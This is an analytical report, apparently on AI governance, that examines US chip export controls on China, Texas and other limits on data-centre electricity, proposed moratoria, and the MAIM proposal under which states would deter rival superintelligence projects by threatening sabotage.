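Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in foreign data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

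BIS reversed that position on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments.

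Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express. The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

### Machines for making chips

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China since 2019, before the American chip controls began. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can also make AI chips, though more slowly and with more waste. The Dutch restricted the most advanced DUV models in 2023, and Chinese fabs bought large numbers of the models that remained legal. They now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

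SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese firms cannot make their circuits any smaller with the machines they have.

In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of the fast memory that AI processors need, along with more types of chipmaking tools, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's output could drop from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's even while growing by about half over those two years, if Nvidia's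 grew 2.5-fold a year.

Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, has estimated how many chips China could make with the lithography machines it already owns, assuming Chinese firms learn to make all the other tools they need. He explains in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that even if they used every suitable machine for AI chips and made no phone chips, their output would be about a tenth of American production through 2035. He doesn't expect China to make good enough DUV machines of its own in large numbers until the 2030s.

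However, if China keeps importing about 90 of the better DUV machines a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it could come close to American production within a decade in some of Brown's scenarios. This requires American growth to slow and China to give AI chips priority, so it is the upper end of what might happen, not a forecast.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop most remaining sales of DUV machines to China and restrict maintenance of machines already there. It would give allied governments eight months to adopt the same limits. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and household electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV machines, so buyers with no connection to AI would face shortages too.

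### How much compute China has

China also gets smuggled chips, in addition to those it buys legally or makes itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. At the upper end of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

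Epoch AI estimated the quantity of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with public allegations about chips that went missing outside China, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases that prosecutors had not proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate. The method allows for possible false claims and assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one might sell. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to support each other, though both depend on guesses about unobserved sales.

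Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The table combines Epoch AI's figures with ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute.

| AI compute available to Chinese companies | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China, by the end of 2025 | About 1.2 |
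| Smuggled, by the end of 2025 | 0.66 (range 0.29 to 1.6) |
| Rented in South-East Asia, October 2026 | Almost 1 |

The total of about 2.8 million matches the central estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, whose range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both organisations' smuggling estimates drew on the same earlier study and the figures in the table come from different dates. Chinese production has also grown since. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria put the stock of Chinese-designed chips alone at around a million H100-equivalents in October 2026, when the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents across all types of chip.

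Estimates of China's share of world compute differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's customs-based figure of about 10% covers AI compute that has ended up in China since 2022. A total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled and rented chips, would be 14% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

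China's compute is also spread across less powerful sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, an American site in Tennessee.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that Chinese developers are not far behind. Both concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Chinese developers make some of the leading ones. In May, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On a narrower test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch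 AI's *Open-weight models*.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and finds that public tests understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

But even an exact figure would not show the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. If Chinese developers would have trailed by four months anyway, the controls made no difference to the gap. If they would have caught up, the controls set them back four months, and by more than that if they would have taken the lead. Both comparisons also partly reflect the difference between open and closed models, and a Chinese company may keep its best model private.

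Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of more capable ones. This takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently. A developer that relies on distillation may stay only a few months behind the leader with far fewer chips, but it would struggle to overtake it. The gap between Chinese and American models could therefore stay small even if the controls had greatly reduced China's ability to lead.

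The controls have not kept all the best chips from Chinese developers. A recent study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The progress of these models therefore partly reflects evasion of the controls, and is weak evidence of what stricter enforcement would have done.

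The gap between the United States and China is much larger in compute than in model capability. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold American lead equals nearly two and a half years of growth. Chinese developers can narrow the compute gap for a single model by concentrating their best chips on one training run. Making up for it is harder when they need to run many experiments or serve many users, and tests of the best models do not measure these disadvantages.

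There is better evidence that chips are scarce and expensive in China. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad on a large scale, which they would have had less reason to do if domestic chips had met their needs. The shortage probably slowed some of their work, but there is no reliable published estimate of the delay.

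### Whether the controls helped China's chip industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that banning chip sales to China strengthens Chinese competitors by leaving them the whole domestic market. He says China's developers will continue to depend on American technology if American companies can sell there. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026 but accepted that national security requires some limits. Nvidia has a financial interest in these sales, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

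Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that China is determined to build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips. He thinks this will take many years, and that selling chips to China would only help Chinese AI in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it too has an interest in limiting these sales.

China's refusal of the H20 and H200 supports Amodei's position on dependence. China turned away hundreds of thousands of chips to protect its own manufacturers, so it is unlikely to let Nvidia make those manufacturers irrelevant. The refusal also means Huawei would have gained many customers in 2026 even without an American ban. Those customers cannot quickly increase Huawei's output, which is limited mainly by tools and memory.

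Huang's reasoning is more persuasive when applied to chipmaking tools. Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Chinese governments had wanted a domestic tool industry long before the controls, but fabs had less reason to try unproven local machines while they could count on foreign ones. Sales to China also help pay for research at ASML and other foreign toolmakers, so losing that revenue could reduce their technical lead.

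The two positions can both be right, because the controls may have widened the compute gap in the 2020s while helping China become less dependent in the 2030s. Supporters think the extra years matter most because AI could become far more powerful during them. This is also Brown's main reason for restricting DUV machines. Opponents give more weight to the period after China can make its own tools, when the United States will no longer be able to restrict China's chip supply this way.

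### A relative advantage

The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and they can succeed without slowing AI as a whole. Customers want more AI chips than TSMC can make, so if Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, it can usually sell one elsewhere. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on rented compute could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia raised its sales forecast on the day it announced the end of H200 shipments.

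The January rule for the H200 followed the same logic. It allowed exports only if they did not reduce supply in the United States, which assumes that Chinese and American buyers compete for the same production. When the United States refuses a sale to China, American developers may therefore get more chips and progress slightly faster.

The H200s in Hong Kong are an exception while they sit idle. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them equal 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Never using them would set the stock back by about 12 days, or less when measured against the larger stock of late 2026. Nvidia or its customers could also resell them.

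Limits on tools reduce world production somewhat, because they prevent Chinese fabs from making chips that nobody else would make instead. The reduction is small at present. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or under 3% of the world total if Nvidia makes two-thirds of it. If Huawei would have made three times as many chips without the controls, world output would have been about 5% higher, and the global stock would be at most three weeks ahead of where it is. The reduction would eventually be far greater if China could otherwise have built an industry as large as America's by the mid-2030s. A treaty that limited every country's chips could slow AI everywhere, but the American controls apply only to some buyers.

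### What keeps the controls going

The controls have lasted because renewing them puts little burden on the government, although companies lose sales and officials have to enforce the rules. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports without asking Congress to approve each change. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the law to respond to new chip designs, resale through other countries and, most recently, rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the law covers rentals, because BIS had asked Congress for additional powers to control them.

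Revisions can also weaken the rules. In November 2025, as part of trade negotiations with China, the government suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned (K&L Gates, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that BIS had added no Chinese companies to its main list of restricted firms since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip controls, which BIS had never enforced.

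China supplies much of the world's rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need, so it can also retaliate by limiting their export. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China has held back such limits during a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Further American controls could end the truce, which gives the White House a reason to delay them.

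The United States also needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan to control chipmaking tools, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would let the United States enforce the limits on foreign companies without their governments' consent. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026 as a violation of Dutch sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It prefers to decide on licences case by case. Allies that resent such pressure may cooperate less on later rules. In early December Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget.

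The US may loosen its limits on chips again even if it tightens those on tools. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Trump suggested he might let Nvidia export its Blackwell chips to China after two or three years, when better chips have surpassed them. China would then have better chips than it can buy today, but American developers would have moved on to newer ones.

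## Legal limits on electricity for data centres

A government can also limit AI by refusing electricity to data centres, without restricting chip sales. Texas did so in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for large data centres until officials had audited them. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is in Texas. Even so, the pause probably set back the world's AI computing by less than a week. Like most governments that restrict data centres, Abbott was concerned with bills, water or the reliability of the grid, not with slowing AI.

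### How a data centre joins the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Any customer that wants 75 megawatts or more at one site, about a tenth of what San Diego uses on average, needs ERCOT's approval. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the steps. The developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines. That company studies whether the grid could carry the extra demand, even during a fault, and whether it would need new lines. ERCOT reviews the studies, the developer signs a connection agreement, and construction goes ahead. Once the site is ready, ERCOT gives final approval to switch on the power. Engineers sometimes have to repeat a study because another large project nearby has since become certain to go ahead.

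This process suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. By August 2026, requests from more than 1,800 projects totalled 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July, Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

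Developers will never build most of the data centres in the queue. If they cost $50 billion per gigawatt, as large AI sites do, the whole queue would cost about $21 trillion, nearly a hundred times what Amazon plans to invest in 2026. A developer loses little by requesting power in several places and building in only one. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, has said that much of the demand will not come to Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). By November 2025, only about 2% of the capacity in ERCOT's large-customer process had drawn power, although many of the other requests were recent.

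ERCOT now plans to study about 300 of the most advanced projects together, in a group it calls Batch Zero. To qualify, most developers had to show that they controlled a site and put up $50,000 per megawatt. For a one-gigawatt AI site, that is $50 million, or 0.1% of the site's cost, so the requirement discourages speculators more than serious developers.

### What the pause stopped

Abbott issued his directive on 3 August. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives reasons that include grid stability, water supplies, public subsidies and the effect on neighbours, but not the dangers of AI. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study and stopped giving final approvals to data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

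The pause had large gaps. Data centres already on the grid kept their power, and developers could still build new ones. ERCOT let sites smaller than 75 megawatts connect as before. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) adds that the directive probably did not cover sites that generate all their own power or the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region.

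A second order closed part of the gap for sites with their own power. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, and a gas-fired power plant needs an air-pollution permit even if it never connects to the grid. Two campaign groups that Kern cites said the regulator had sent out preliminary approvals within days for three gas plants meant to supply data centres, though Abbott's press secretary said the regulator had approved nothing. The regulator later suspended some permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). It returned to normal reviews on 16 November, after eight weeks. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

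The pause on grid connections has lasted longer. ERCOT plans to publish its audit results on 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission will discuss them a week later. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that no project in the first group will move forward before then.

ERCOT (2026) provides the clearest measure of the delay. It listed 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency mines that had completed every step except the final approval. Their planned demand totalled 6,608 megawatts, to be reached over five years. If all of them had opened on 3 August and grown steadily, they would have been using about 0.5 gigawatts by 17 December. That is 1.6% of the roughly 30 gigawatts that AI used worldwide in mid-2026, or about six days' growth in computing at 2.6-fold a year. The true delay is probably shorter, because the sites were due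 to open at different times later in the year and some are not for AI.

Projects at an earlier stage may wait longer. ERCOT was supposed to deliver the Batch Zero study by 9 April 2027 but has said it will miss that date, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). It has not set a new date or announced how many projects the audit has eliminated. By 5 November, 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions about their effect on local communities.

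Work continued at the largest sites. Oracle had completed six of the eight buildings on its Abilene campus by September, enough for about 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, in the middle of the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

### A stricter moratorium in 2027

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the state legislature passed new protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January, and the legislature sits until May.

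The moratorium might affect about 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas, another 4.6 gigawatts with permits, and a further 90 at an earlier stage, according to estimates by the research firm Modo Energy cited in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. The 25 gigawatts alone are nearly as much as AI used worldwide in mid-2026, so a moratorium that stopped construction could noticeably slow AI, even if part of that capacity is for other purposes. Energy News Beat reports in *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* that Hinojosa has since said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. A pause of a few months on new permits would mostly affect sites due to open in 2028 or later.

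Investors took the promise seriously. Within days of the election, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave had fallen by almost 19% and shares in Oracle by 9%. But investors may not have expected less AI computing overall, because competitors could build in other states.

The legislature may prefer regulation to a long pause. A majority of state senators have signed on to a bill that would, from September 2027, set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks.

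### Longer limits in Singapore and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using about 7% of its electricity and the city had little land or renewable power to spare. It ended the pause in January 2022 and then selected new projects by competition, favouring efficient designs. In 2023 it chose four, with about 80 megawatts between them. Developers had meanwhile begun building in the Malaysian state of Johor, a few dozen kilometres away, which is close enough to serve customers in Singapore. The pause limited Singapore's own electricity use, but much of the computing moved to Johor.

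Ireland's limit has lasted longer. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a congested part of the grid and whether it could generate its own power or reduce its demand when asked. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then in effect stopped offering data centres new connections in Dublin and expected the pause to last until about 2028. Developers who already had contracts kept expanding. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator decided that new sites could connect again if they supply enough generation or storage to match their demand.

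Neither government stopped data centres that were already running or under contract, so even a limit lasting several years took effect slowly. Dublin also shows that a rise in a city's or country's electricity use after a restriction is poor evidence that the restriction failed, because use might have risen more without it.

### How developers find other power

A developer that cannot wait for the grid can build a power plant. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), written by lawyers shortly after Abbott's directive, advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. The oil company Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft for 20 years from a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant in west Texas with no grid connection, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. The plant could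 run about a million AI chips. Such a plant costs little compared with the chips it powers, but it takes time to build. Chevron expects to start deliveries only in 2028, although a much smaller gas-powered site like xAI's can be ready within months.

Another option is for a data centre to buy the output of an existing power station directly. Amazon wants half the output of a Texas nuclear plant, and the state has until 12 December to decide, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. This may get a data centre running sooner, but it adds no electricity to the region and leaves less for other customers.

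A developer can also agree to use less power when supplies are short. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect large data centres in an emergency. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* explains that the law's supporters wanted to prevent a repeat of the blackouts during the 2021 winter storm, when more than 200 people died. Utility Dive reports that in July 2026, in one of the first major cases under the law, regulators required a data centre to be able to cut its entire demand within 30 minutes.

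A site that the grid operator disconnected for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1% of its computing, while a site that waits a year for a connection loses all of that year's computing. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because they need their full capacity only for a few peak hours. Requiring data centres to switch off during those hours may therefore let more of them connect and speed up AI development.

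### Proposals for a national moratorium

A national limit would be harder to avoid than a state limit. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law and explicitly lifted the ban, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*.

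The sponsors of this bill do give the dangers of AI as a reason, along with jobs, privacy, electricity bills and the environment. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Sanders, introducing the bill, said AI and robotics would affect "even our very survival as human beings on this planet". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center* (2026) says one purpose of the bill is to slow development so that government oversight can catch up. After the November elections, Sanders went further and called for laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

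The effect of a national moratorium would depend on where the chips went. Suppose that the United States, where about 72% of AI compute goes, installed no new chips for a year while the stock in other countries grew at its usual rate of 2.6-fold a year. The world's stock would end the year about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If other countries could power every chip that American companies would have installed, the world would lose no computing. The bill would make that less likely, because it would restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026).

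The bill has little chance of passing. Most members of Congress in both parties have rejected a moratorium, and opponents argue that it would give China the lead in AI. President Trump has instead asked technology companies to build their own power supplies, which addresses complaints about household electricity bills without slowing data centre construction.

### Whether power is now the tightest limit

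The argument that electricity is the main limit on AI rests on what companies do to get it. They pay for private gas plants, seek half of a nuclear station's output and accept disconnection in emergencies, none of which they would need to do if grid power were plentiful. The 17 Texas projects also show that a finished site can lack only electricity.

Other evidence suggests that the supply of chips is a tighter limit than electricity. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits, people considering the future of Texas data centres should worry more about problems such as getting enough chips. Nvidia's confidence that it can replace lost Chinese customers also suggests that chips are scarce. If a lack of electricity were holding back AI worldwide, buyers would be delaying orders and chips would be piling up in warehouses. Epoch AI inferred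 the backlog of sold but uninstalled chips at the end of 2025 from an assumption about normal installation times, so the backlog is not evidence that chips are piling up.

Chips therefore seem to be the tighter limit worldwide, while power determines where and how soon companies can use them. This could change quickly. Doubling AI's electricity use in a year would require another 30 gigawatts, more than everything under construction in Texas.

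### How local limits could add up

Restrictions in one region do little to slow AI development while other regions have room for its projects. As more regions impose restrictions, projects move to the remaining ones, which eventually run short of grid capacity, turbines or residents willing to live near data centres. Suppose ten regions each host a tenth of new AI computing, and each could take a quarter more than it does now. Two regions could close to new projects without reducing the total, because the other eight could absorb all their projects, but a third closure would reduce it.

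| Regions that close | New computing lost | How far behind the world's stock is after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | No delay |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1 month |
| 4 | 25% | 2 months |
| 5 | 37.5% | 3 months |

The numbers are invented, except for the 2.6-fold annual growth behind the last column. Real regions differ greatly in size, and Texas alone might count as two or three of these ten. Developers could also raise the threshold by building private power plants, if they could get turbines and permits.

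Public opposition makes it more likely that many places will act at about the same time. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that American voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November 2026, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. These voters' decisions can slow AI even if they disagree about it or never think about it. But developers can win many of them over by paying for grid upgrades, using less water and supplying their own power. Local limits would then loosen, even if AI had become more dangerous.

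## Proposals for states to stop AI projects by sabotage or by treaty

A state or city that refuses electricity to data centres cannot stop companies from building elsewhere. Some proposals would restrain the leading developers in every country. Under one, rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Under another, governments would agree to halt the development of more capable AI. No government has adopted either plan. Both require states to know what their rivals are doing, and a halt might have to last for decades.

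### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

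The argument starts from a state's fear that a rival will build superintelligence. A rival that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that no other country could resist, and a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger every country. Promises would not remove this fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that American assurances of peaceful intentions would reassure Russia.

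The threatened state could also act, because training a leading model takes very large data centres with billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that attacks could disable data centres for months, but the evidence is redacted.

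A government that expects sabotage gains little by racing ahead, so it holds back or negotiates. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already have the motives and abilities to sabotage each other's AI projects, so MAIM is partly a prediction. They also recommend it because they think open threats with understood limits are safer than surprise attacks.

Despite the name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would act before its rival's AI was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is not reassuring, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran within six months of their essay, and the United States and China, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons with which to respond.

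The proposal orders a state's possible responses by severity. The state would begin by spying on the project, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and the conflict might finally spread beyond AI. With each step, the state would warn the rival and leave it time to stop.

Several measures are meant to make sabotage less dangerous. States would tell each other which projects they considered threatening and how they might respond. They would put AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also share information about their projects and eventually allow inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, to prevent attacks on sites that only serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid fortifying their projects in ways that would alarm their rivals.

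### Where a state would draw the line

Deterrence normally requires the other side to know which act will bring a response. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction, finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for successful deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, explains that red lines are difficult to draw for AI because it improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A developer could proceed in steps that were each too small to justify an attack.

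Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. This is clearer than a term such as "human-level AI", but a developer could still approach it gradually by giving AI systems more and more of the work.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the line might also come too late, because a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits once they had inspections.

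They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but is probably more cautious than it would be without the threat. But in both cases a country gives up little by staying well clear of the limit. An AI developer that did so would give up revenue and perhaps its lead, so vague threats would probably restrain it less.

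### Whether states could see the danger in time

A state that watches a rival's chips and data centres may miss advances in methods. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost much less than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

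The opposite mistake, overestimating a rival's progress, could start an unnecessary conflict. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials order sabotage because they wrongly conclude that China is close to superintelligence.

False alarms could outnumber real ones even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Suppose too that spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

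0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

With these invented numbers, a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. It might attack anyway, because it could expect to lose everything by ignoring a real bid. Its rival would know this and might consider striking first.

Spying on a rival's progress can also help a state copy it, which gives the rival a reason to be more secretive. But a defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, argued that stealing a model narrows the gap between the two countries, so the state that stole it would have less reason to attack.

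Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. That is true, but states would have to cooperate on inspections while preparing to sabotage each other. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, point out that security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for foreign states to observe the work and interrupt it.

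*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks a US national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. The paper drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. If that strategy succeeded, MAIM would lose the mutual vulnerability on which it depends.

### How long sabotage would delay a project

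In a March 2025 RAND commentary, the political scientists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a state that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would if it were attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. If states threatened only the riskiest kinds of research, the rival would have a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money and time from AI to protection.

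The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the leading projects are highly concentrated and that their data centres produce so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. The number of targets depends on whether the aim is to slow AI development worldwide or to stop one project. The largest AI data centre accounts for only a few per cent of the world's AI computing, but one project may rely on a handful of such sites.

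Projects could also become harder to stop if developers spread them across linked sites or put them underground, as the UAE has considered doing since the Gulf strikes. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild what they lose.

The table shows how quickly new chips could make up for a single attack. It assumes that a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, and that the attack does not affect deliveries.

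| Share of the country's AI chips destroyed | Months behind at once | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Half | 8.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Nine tenths | 28.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

The real delay would be longer, because the owners would need new buildings and power connections as well as chips. Damage that left the chips intact would usually cause a shorter delay. To hold a rival back for many years, a state would have to keep attacking or cut off the supply of new chips, and either would mean a long conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to be temporary, and hope it would hold for some years until states could replace it with a more stable system of verification.

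### The danger of war

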